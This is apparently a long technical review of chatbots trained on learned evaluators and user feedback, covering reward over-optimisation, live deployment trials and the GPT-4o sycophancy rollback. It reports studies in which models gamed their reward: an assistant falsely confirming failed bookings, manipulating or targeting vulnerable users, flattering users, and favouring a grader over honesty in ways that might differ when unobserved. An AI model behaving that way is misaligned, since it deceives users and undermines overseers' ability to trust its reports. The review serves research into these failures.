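Suppose each turn has a reward of −1 and a refund takes at least four turns. In one fragment, the operator asks for the order number and looks up the purchase, which leaves two turns. In another, the operator apologises twice, which leaves four. The rewards in each fragment sum to −2, so the usual model predicts that readers will choose each half the time. The efficient fragment has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and the apologetic one has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 4) = 2. The regret model applies the logistic function to the difference of 2 and predicts that 88% of readers will choose the efficient fragment.

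If readers judge by regret and the program assumes sums, the program will learn that a useful question scores 0 and a pointless apology −1. These scores already include effects on the rest of the conversation, so they measure how good a decision was and are not rewards in the usual sense. The program could also learn +1 and 0, because adding 1 to every turn raises both fragments' totals equally when they have the same length. With those scores, maximising the sum favours a policy that keeps asking useful-sounding questions and never finishes. Knox and colleagues found that learning from sums performed catastrophically badly in their simulated tasks of variable length unless they added a fix for this.

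They prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies. Comparisons based on sums can fail in two further cases. If people never make errors, their choices show that winning a disputed claim is better than a voucher and losing it is worse, but not whether the gamble is worth taking. If each fragment contains a single turn, as in the usual training of language models, the comparisons do not show how much later rewards should count. Skalse and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about noisy comparisons because they allowed fragments of different lengths and took the discount factor as known.

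To see how people judge, Knox and colleagues collected preferences from crowd workers about a delivery game on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most moves lost a point or two. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better, and rewards learned with it led to better policies. The result may not fully apply to conversations. A player can see that a vehicle is heading towards a sheep, but someone reading a refund conversation may not know that a better reply was available. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise good decisions, which people are less likely to do where they lack expertise. Readers may also judge by regret when a mistake is obvious and by the tone of the replies when it isn't.

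The table compares an inferred reward with an evaluator trained on ratings or reactions.

| | Inferred reward (IRL) | Learned evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The demonstrators usually choose well, and the model describes how they choose | The rating or reaction reflects what users value |
| Data | Conversations worth learning from, without ratings | Conversations of any quality, with ratings or reactions |
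| Output | One of many rewards that explain the same choices | The expected rating, or the probability of a reaction, for a response or conversation |
| Time horizon | The whole conversation, though the division of reward between turns is partly arbitrary | Usually the next reaction, or a later outcome if the log includes it |
| Transfer to new settings | Possible if the assumptions about the reward are right, but behaviour alone gives no guarantee | Reliable only for similar users and responses |
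| Typical failure | Treats a habit or mistake as a preference | Credits a response with a reaction that had another cause |

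## Optimising against an evaluator: re-ranking, reinforcement learning and human checks

An evaluator can predict ratings well and still be a poor optimisation target, because optimisation changes the replies it has to score. *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement* (Deriu and Cieliebak, 2019) tested an evaluator called AutoJudge for both re-ranking and reinforcement learning. It helped with re-ranking, but using it as the reward for reinforcement learning made a chatbot much worse.

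### AutoJudge in both roles

Deriu and Cieliebak trained five chatbots on Twitter conversations. They let two copies of each chatbot talk to each other for ten turns, starting from each of 100 contexts. This produced 500 conversations with 5,000 replies, and three crowd workers rated every reply from 1 to 5. Their evaluator, AutoJudge, learned to predict these ratings using ADEM's formula without the part that needs a reference answer.

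AutoJudge's predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the ratings in conversations that started from new contexts. When the researchers left one chatbot out of the training data and tested it on that chatbot's replies, the correlation was 0.54. The crowd workers agreed with each other only moderately (the median correlation between two workers was 0.40), which limits how well any evaluator could do.

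For re-ranking, each of the five chatbots proposed a reply and AutoJudge picked one. Crowd workers then rated 100 whole conversations from each system. The combined system averaged 3.47, compared with 3.31 for the best single chatbot and an average of 2.74 across the five. The 0.16 lead over the best chatbot is small enough that luck may explain part of it. But choosing replies at random would probably have scored about 2.74, so AutoJudge did pick better replies, or at least better chatbots.

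For reinforcement learning, Deriu and Cieliebak started from a chatbot that people had rated 2.78 and used AutoJudge's scores as the reward. Over 80 episodes, the average return rose from 21.74 to 37.41, or from about 2.2 to 3.7 points per reply if these conversations also had ten turns. But the conversations became incoherent or useless. When the return was highest, the chatbot ended every reply before the first word, so all its messages were empty.

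Deriu and Cieliebak believe that AutoJudge gave high scores to empty and repetitive replies because its training data contained none. When they added artificial bad examples, AutoJudge's correlation with human ratings fell to 0.50 and reinforcement learning did not improve. Changing the number of conversations per update and the learning algorithm didn't help either, so unstable training was probably not the main cause.

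The unfamiliar chatbot on which AutoJudge achieved a correlation of 0.54 was trained on the same Twitter data as the others, so it would make much the same mistakes. Reinforcement learning favours any reply that scores highly, including replies with mistakes that no ordinary chatbot makes. The correlation doesn't show that AutoJudge can judge those replies.

### How the two uses differ

Suppose the quality of a hotel chatbot's replies follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so sending the highest-scoring of 16 replies raises the average score by 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5.

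Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of this is real. With averages of zero, it is

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Quality and evaluator error have equal variance here, so half the gain in score comes from higher quality and half from lucky error. The score rises by 2.5 and quality by 1.25, whereas selecting with a perfect evaluator would have raised quality by 1.77. The score overstates the improvement, but quality keeps rising with more candidates. The best of 1,000 gains 4.6 in score and 2.3 in quality.

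Now suppose one reply in 10,000 is blank. A blank reply has a quality of −3, but the evaluator, which was not trained on any blank replies, gives it a score of 8, higher than almost any ordinary reply.

| How the system chooses | Blank replies | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 0.01% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best of 16 | 0.16% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Best of 100 | 1% | 3.6 | 1.7 |
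| Best of 1,000 | 10% | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Best of 10,000 | 63% | 7.1 | −0.9 |
| Policy that always sends a blank | 100% | 8.0 | −3.0 |

Re-ranking n candidates can make a reply at most n times as likely as it was before. A re-ranker with 16 candidates rarely sends a blank reply, even if the evaluator scores blanks highly, because the candidates rarely include one. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Whenever training samples a blank reply, the high score makes the policy more likely to produce blanks, so it samples them more often in the next round.

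Reinforcement learning can also change a policy's replies gradually. If the evaluator scores short replies slightly higher, the policy learns to write shorter ones, and the next update starts from those and shortens them further. After many updates, its typical reply may be one that the original chatbot would almost never have written and that no rater ever saw.

The KL divergence from the starting policy measures the difference. For the best of n it is at most about

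ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.8 for 16 candidates. A policy that always sends the blank has a divergence of ln 10,000 = 9.2. A penalty on divergence therefore makes the blank expensive, but it gives much less protection against bad replies that the starting policy already sends often. If a chatbot answers "I'm not sure" a tenth of the time, making that its only answer costs just 2.3.

### Measuring over-optimisation

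Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how far a score can be optimised before quality falls. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled the better response in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller evaluators on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each small evaluator and checked the results with the gold model.

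The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small evaluator's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α describes the early improvement, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation sets in. For best of n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates. The whole gain disappears only at a divergence of 25, or about 200 billion candidates. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

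Larger evaluators had a smaller β, so the company could optimise further against them. More data also helped, but evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty on divergence had the same effect as stopping reinforcement learning earlier, and did not raise the best gold score it could reach at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

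At the same divergence, reinforcement learning gained less than best of n, but it also over-optimised less, and its gold score eventually peaked higher. A learned evaluator may therefore still work as a reward, even though AutoJudge failed. A company needs to stop optimising before the gold score peaks, and it can't identify that point from the score it is optimising.

These curves date from 2022 and leave open how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a law for this. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

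√min(ln M, K)

Increasing the divergence K beyond about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, brings no further gain because the comparisons contain too little information to identify better responses. In best-of-n selection, K grows with ln n, so ten times as many comparisons justify choosing among roughly ten times as many candidates.

They tested the part of the law that concerns M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion. Each evaluator learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. With error-free comparisons, √ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some tests, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact curve. If the gain is proportional to √ln M, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the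 gain by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues also added noise that reversed about a third of the comparisons, and the growth had much the same shape. But they did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. Neither study used human raters, so the curves leave out any error that the gold model shares with the evaluator. If both models score long answers higher than people would, the gold score can keep rising after people have started to object.

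### When people preferred the result

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023) used a learned reward to improve a system for MultiWOZ's travel bookings in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*. They first used an automatic measure to score each training conversation on suitable suggestions, answered requests and similarity to the human wording. They then trained a reward model to score individual turns so that the totals ranked the conversations in the same order. Comparing three or five conversations at a time worked better than comparing two.

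To train the policy, they minimised

−α E_π[R] − E_log[R × log π(a|h)]

where R is the learned reward, π(a|h) is the probability of reply a after conversation h, and α is a small weight, 0.1 in the main tests. The second part imitates replies from the log but gives more weight to those with a higher reward. A logged reply with a reward of 0.9 counts three times as much as one with 0.3. Only the first part lets the policy earn reward for replies of its own.

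The baseline system, which imitated all logged replies equally, had an overall automatic score of 97.8. Weighting the replies raised the score to 106.3, and adding the first part raised it to 106.8. Nearly all the improvement came from choosing better examples to imitate, which gives the policy little opportunity to exploit the reward model. The reward was learned from the same automatic score, so the score is not an independent test.

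Feng and colleagues therefore asked ten people to rate replies at 50 points in test conversations. Their system scored higher for appropriateness and fluency than two strong competing systems, GPT-Critic and CASPI. The raters didn't see the original system without the reward, so their ratings support the complete system but don't show how much the reward contributed.

*WeaSuLπ* (Khandelwal, 2021) moved further from logged data by training a social chatbot in conversations with a simulated user. Three classifiers scored each reply for relevance, coherence and whether it moved the conversation forward. A reward model learned to prefer human replies and high-scoring generated replies to other replies. As in GDPL, training alternated between updating the reward model and updating the chatbot.

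Three judges compared the new chatbot with a version of GPT-2 by reading 200 pairs of simulated conversations about everyday topics. They preferred the new chatbot in 76% of cases and GPT-2 in 13%. For conversations based on personal profiles, the figures were 71% and 17%. The lead was smaller for single replies (41% against 28% on everyday topics), as one would expect if the reward mainly helped with planning. But the two chatbots also had different designs, and the judges did not see the new one without its reward training.

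Updating the reward model may explain why this chatbot avoided the problem seen with AutoJudge. Training on fresh conversations exposes the evaluator to the mistakes the policy is making now, which artificial bad examples miss if the developer didn't think of them. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new evaluator trained for each, raises the predicted gold score by βd ln k. The formula assumes that every new evaluator is as good as the first, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

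The choice of user signal matters even for re-ranking. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies that Meta's BlenderBot had sent to the public to train separate classifiers, each predicting a different property of the user's next message. For each new reply, BlenderBot generated 20 candidates and one classifier selected among them. Five crowd workers compared each selected reply with one from the original system, and a language model checked the replies for unwanted behaviour.

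| What the classifier looked for in the next message | Wins minus losses (percentage points) | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, no re-ranking | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any message at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

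Choosing replies that would keep the user talking did not improve the chatbot in the crowd workers' judgement, and it made the chatbot more controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have provoked people into answering. Selecting for long user messages produced the largest lead but also more unfriendly replies, while selecting for joy improved both measures of behaviour. All four signals increased the share of replies that asked for information, from 33% to between 46% and 60%, though some of the questions were off topic.

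Limiting the choice to 20 candidates prevents a system from sending blank replies, because it almost never writes them. The limit offers little protection against provocative replies, which an ordinary chatbot writes fairly often. Even a classifier that predicted the signal perfectly would favour these replies, because the error is in the signal itself. The crowd workers' judgements are also limited, because they read single replies and never talked to a chatbot that kept asking questions.

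### Learning to please the scorer

Reinforcement learning gives a system more opportunity to exploit a poor signal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each round of training used new conversations with the latest version of the model.

In one setting, a user asked for a booking, such as a flight, but the booking software returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad feedback if the assistant mentioned it. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A traveller would give positive feedback long before discovering at the airport that the booking had failed.

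The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of them, for example by questioning whether the weather was good enough for the trip. The filter was worse at recognising this behaviour, so training continued to reward it. Adding general safety data did little to reduce harmful replies in a therapy-like setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

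In that therapy-like setting, most simulated users rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their habits, while still advising everyone else properly. It continued to target these users when the background information did not openly describe them as gullible.

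Such targeting can barely affect a company's averages. If encouragement raises approval within the 2% from 20% to 90%, approval across all users rises by only 1.4 percentage points. The targeting also loses no approval among the other 98%, because the policy can treat them as before. In Williams and colleagues' tests, standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

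No real users took part, and language models supplied the feedback, so the experiment can't show how many people would reward such replies. It does show that a policy can find and exploit a small group of users if the group exists and its messages identify it. An evaluator trained on real thumbs-ups could give a policy the same incentive if it reads enough of the conversation to recognise the group.

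A model may also learn to reason about what the scoring program, or grader, rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. A model that tries to score well behaves just like one that tries to help its users as long as the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers had to make the model believe that the two differed.

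They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users preferred double ones. For the other copy, they said the opposite. If both copies follow the grader, the first will use single quotation marks more often than the second. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes identified this as a test and followed the users' preference because they predicted that graders would reward it.

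On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader over users more strongly than earlier versions did. The grader's influence also grew relative to that of OpenAI's leadership, while the balance between users and leadership changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

Another test, this one of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The figures show how often it broke the promise.

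| Invented documents | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Reversing the documents changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward.

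The tasks involved code, for which the model had received a lot of automatic grading, and OpenAI had not yet given these versions safety training. A chatbot trained on thumbs-ups might not develop the same habit. If it did, training the evaluator on more examples might not remove it, because a model that correctly guesses what the evaluator rewards gets full marks. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model could also do well in safety tests but behave differently where it expects no grading.

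### Checks before release

A company can start by scoring the new version with a second evaluator that wasn't used in training. In the best-of-16 example, suppose the second evaluator's errors are as large as the first's but independent of them. The measured gain is 2.5 with the first evaluator but averages 1.25 with the second, which is the true gain in quality. The first figure is higher because choosing the top-scoring reply favours replies that the first evaluator overrates, and the second evaluator is no more likely to overrate those replies than any others.

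This works only if the evaluators make different mistakes. If half the variance of their errors is shared, the second evaluator's score rises by 1.9 although quality has still risen by only 1.25. Two evaluators trained on the same thumbs-ups will both give cheerful farewells high scores, even if one is much larger than the other. A model trained on expert judgements, or a check of whether the booking exists, would be more independent. The company should also run these checks on conversations like those used in training. Williams and colleagues found that general benchmarks missed behaviour that appeared only with certain users.

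People then need to compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which. In Pang and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 often disagreed with experts about which of two replies was better, while crowd workers agreed with them much more often. But GPT-3.5 agreed with the experts over 90% of the time on narrower questions, such as whether a reply was unfriendly. A company could therefore use a model to look for specific faults in many conversations and have people make the overall judgement. Newer models are better judges, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest they still overlook errors that users notice.

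If people really prefer the new version 55% of the time, the company needs about 800 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. For a true preference of 60%, about 200 are enough. But 200 random conversations would include only about four from a group that makes up 2% of users. Reviewers should therefore also read the highest-scoring replies and those on which the two evaluators disagree most. They also need to see what the booking software returned so that they don't mistake a false confirmation for good service.

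Off-policy estimation uses the log to predict how a new policy would perform without letting it talk to anyone. If the old policy μ produced n logged replies, the estimate for the new policy π is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ, with wᵢ = π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|sᵢ)

where rᵢ is the recorded result after reply aᵢ in situation sᵢ. The weight makes a reply count more if the new policy would send it more often.

Suppose the old chatbot decides at random whether to ask travellers about their budget, and does so 80% of the time. Of 1,000 logged conversations, 800 included the question, and 480 of these led to a suitable booking, while 80 of the other 200 did. A new policy would ask 95% of the time, so the weights are 0.95/0.80 = 1.19 for conversations with the question and 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 for those without it. The estimated booking rate for the new policy is (480 × 1.19 + 80 × 0.25)/1,000 = 59%, compared with 56%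 for the old one.

The method needs the probability that the old policy would choose each reply, and human operators don't record one. A re-ranker that always sends the highest-scoring candidate creates a similar problem unless the company adds some randomness. The result r also has to be worth predicting. If r is a thumbs-up, the estimate may correctly predict that a chatbot will get more of them even though it lies about bookings.

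Long conversations cause a more serious difficulty, because the weights of successive replies multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to send each of ten replies, the conversation has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For a language model, the multiplication starts within a single reply. A ratio of 1.05 per token gives a weight of about 17,000 after 200 tokens. The usual measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size:

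(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

If one of 1,000 conversations has a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 4. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it towards the old policy's performance. The method is therefore most useful for small changes to the policy, or for choices among a few kinds of reply.

A version called the doubly robust estimator starts with an evaluator's prediction and uses the log to correct it:

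V̂ = (1/n) Σ [q̂(sᵢ,π) + wᵢ(rᵢ − q̂(sᵢ,aᵢ))]

Here q̂(s,a) is the predicted result of a reply, and q̂(s,π) is the average prediction for the replies that the new policy would send. For single replies, the estimate is right on average if the log covers the new policy's replies and either the predictions or the recorded probabilities are correct. But if the new policy sends blank messages and the old one never did, the log has no data to correct the evaluator's high scores for them. Learning how people react to a new kind of reply requires sending it to some of them.

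## Live tests of chatbots trained on user signals

At least four companies have tested chatbots trained on user signals with the public and described the results. All four report changes in user signals, but there is much less evidence on whether users were better off.

### Chai's month-long trial

Chai runs an app in which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tested re-ranking in this app in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Their chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels. It drafted four replies, and an evaluator built on the much smaller GPT-2 picked one.

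The evaluators learned from Chai's log without annotators. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply rather than press the button for a new one, and a third whether the user would do both. Each evaluator served a separate group of new users for 30 days, and a fourth group used the chatbot without an evaluator. The table shows the changes relative to the fourth group.

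| What the evaluator predicted | Messages per conversation | Requests for a new reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| No request for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The first evaluator produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, so Chai would have picked the worst of the three for retention if it had measured only conversation length. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points, which makes the gap between the first two rows fairly convincing, but not the gap between the last two. It is unclear why retention differed, because all three evaluators reduced requests for new replies by about the same amount.

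*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that among users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, those with the most sessions had shorter ones than average, while those with the longest sessions came back less often. These are correlations, and may only reflect different kinds of people using a chatbot differently. Chai assigned its users at random, so its result is stronger evidence that an evaluator can lengthen conversations without improving retention as much.

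Irvine and colleagues saw no sign of over-optimisation in the user signal. Choosing among 16 replies made conversations 13.6% longer than choosing among four. But the researchers didn't measure whether returning users were glad they had spent the time.

### Hearts and farewells at Meta

Han and colleagues went beyond re-ranking and used P[Love], their predictor of heart reactions, to train the chatbot itself. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three were trained with a helpfulness reward, weighted 0.7, and a safety reward, weighted 0.3, both learned from expert annotators' comparisons. The weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

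| | P[Love] weight 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Responses that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The P[Love] score rose by 18% and 33%, while hearts from real users rose by 9.7% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 18.7%) and 28% (18.7% to 37.4%). Hearts rose less than the score, but much of the improvement carried over to live use, unlike AutoJudge's high scores for empty messages. Han and colleagues calculated the intervals as if every prompt were independent. Because one enthusiastic user can give many hearts, the true uncertainty is greater, and the smaller gain may be due to chance.

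Farewells are the most obvious side effect, but the word "bye" can't explain much of the increase in hearts. If messages containing it were still twice as likely as average to get a heart, as in the training data, raising their share by 2.1 percentage points would increase hearts by only about 2%. Han and colleagues believe the main change was a more cheerful tone. Response length hardly changed, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

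Ending conversations early could also have raised the rate of hearts by reducing the number of messages. Both versions trained with P[Love] asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to close the conversation. Suppose a user normally sends ten messages and gives one heart at the end. If the chatbot says goodbye after eight and still gets the heart, the rate of hearts per message rises by 25% although the user is no happier. Meta's headline figures count hearts per prompt, so they can't separate this effect from greater satisfaction. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

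Of the experiment's measures, helpfulness is the closest to the underlying outcome. Han and colleagues report declines of 4% and 16%, but percentage changes in this score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. Differences in the score are more informative, because the helpfulness model was trained on pairs of responses so that a difference of d corresponds to a preference probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). If the published scores are on that scale, annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time over the version that lost 0.25, and 52% of the time over the version with the smaller P[Love] weight.

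So users gave more hearts to a chatbot that annotators would probably find slightly less helpful. The annotators may have undervalued warmth, which matters to someone looking for company. But the extra hearts are weak evidence of lasting satisfaction, because in Han and colleagues' retention analysis, a difference of 0.028 percentage points in the heart rate corresponds to only about 0.02% higher odds of returning.

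### CharacterFlywheel and the failure of version 12

Nie and colleagues tested whole versions of Meta's AI characters, each in a seven-day A/B test against the existing system. They measured the breadth of engagement (the average share of days on which a user was active) and its depth (the amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active).

Depth, like average session length, can rise because less active users leave. Suppose 1,000 users send an average of 20 messages each, and the 200 least active send five each. If those 200 stop using the product, the average rises 19% to 23.75, although nobody is sending more messages. Breadth would fall in that case.

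The table shows the eight versions deployed after the public launch. Each win rate is how often a learned reward model preferred the new version's response to its predecessor's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
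| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions raised engagement. This is true of each measure separately, but only six versions raised both, and only four (10, 11, 13 and 14) raised both by more than the margin of error. Some of the gains came from images rather than better rewards. Version 9 let users ask for images, and version 10 could also add them unprompted. Nie and colleagues credit images with a 1.7% gain in breadth for version 9, nearly all of that version's gain in breadth, and call them the main driver of engagement in version 10.

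Version 12 had the highest win rate on conversations from user traffic, 70.7%, yet depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, and breadth did not change. Trained annotators, rather than users, compared responses in conversations with the public and with internal testers, and chose the more engaging one. The preference model learned from those choices and was the main reward in reinforcement learning. The win rate therefore predicts annotators' preferences, which users did not share.

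It is less clear whether version 12 was also trained on predicted user signals. Nie and colleagues say the reward combined the preference model with classifiers for user signals, but they don't give version 12's exact mix. They later cite "failure of the V12 experiment" as a reason not to use such classifiers directly in reinforcement learning, which suggests that version 12's training used them in some way. The failure is good evidence that a learned score can rise without users becoming more engaged, but it can't establish that the user signals caused the failure.

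They also mention version 12's heavy use of emojis, but their own figures don't support this very well. Emojis appeared in 16.7% of its responses, compared with 15.9% for version 11 and 20.2% for version 10.

After this failure, Nie and colleagues decided to keep the new version's win rate, as measured by the reward model, below 65% and ideally around 60%. A very high win rate suggests that the new version's responses have moved too far from those the reward model learned from, and the ceiling is meant to stop training before that happens.

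There is little evidence for a ceiling of 65% in particular. Version 11 exceeded it on user traffic and was one of the most successful releases. Version 14 came after the ceiling was set and reached 68.1%, with the largest gain in breadth. Version 12 stands out for the 27-point gap between its two win rates, compared with 11 points for the next-largest gap. Nie and colleagues also treat a wide gap as a warning, and it looks like a better test than the ceiling, although one failure is little evidence for a rule.

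They kept the classifiers for thumbs-ups and continued conversations, but only to help select training data. For each prompt, existing models write several responses, and the highest-scoring one enters the training set if its score passes a threshold. As in re-ranking, this limits the damage that a biased classifier can do in each round. In a small study, the classifiers' scores kept rising from version 7 to version 12, so they would not have been useful for detecting the failure.

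### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. This was OpenAI's early assessment, and the company did not publish a comparison with the same update trained without the ratings.

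Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI's teams blamed the April update's sycophancy on giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked. However, OpenAI returned to its March version, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. The April update's new reward is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

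Before release, the update did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. According to four employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It relied on the users' response and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

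Version 12 of CharacterFlywheel failed because users didn't respond as the reward model predicted, whereas the GPT-4o update failed even though test users responded well. The evidence that the update made ChatGPT worse comes from public complaints and from OpenAI's judgement that the behaviour broke its rules. The people who complained may not have been typical users, but they described a real fault. One user jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Someone who proposed it seriously might give that answer a thumbs-up and later lose money on the café.

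OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned trials with volunteers and gave more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

*GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI figures suggesting that sycophancy decreased with GPT-5, released in August 2025. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users. These figures don't show which change caused the decrease. The commentary also warns that training against obvious flattery may leave flattery that is harder to detect.

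### How well the safeguards work

Han and colleagues kept rewarding Meta's chatbot for helpfulness and safety when they added P[Love], but both scores still got worse. One likely reason is that each reward had its own set of prompts, so on the P[Love] prompts an unnecessary goodbye could earn a high score without losing any points for helpfulness.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding P[Love] only when a response also scores highly for helpfulness, but they left this for future work. Under this rule, a hotel chatbot would get no credit for a cheerful reply that ignored the traveller's question about parking. The idea is sensible, but it would need a helpfulness evaluator that could detect a false booking confirmation.

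Reducing the weight on the user signal limits both the damage and the benefit. With a weight of 0.1, helpfulness fell only slightly and Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes, but the share of responses containing "bye" still nearly tripled. For each 1% increase in hearts, the version with the larger weight lost 0.009 points of helpfulness and the one with the smaller weight lost 0.007. These rates are practically the same given the uncertainty about the hearts, so the experiment did not find a weight that increased hearts without reducing helpfulness.

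Correcting the evaluator may not be enough either. To stop their reward model from rewarding emojis, Nie and colleagues removed them all from the text before it was scored. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns. The researchers now also clean the conversations used as prompts.

The evidence for training on fresh data is better. Nie and colleagues trained one copy of a model on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on the fresh prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Their reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on annotations up to November 2024 agreed with annotators on 62% of comparisons from stored conversations in the December batch, and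 on 74% when its training included the December data.

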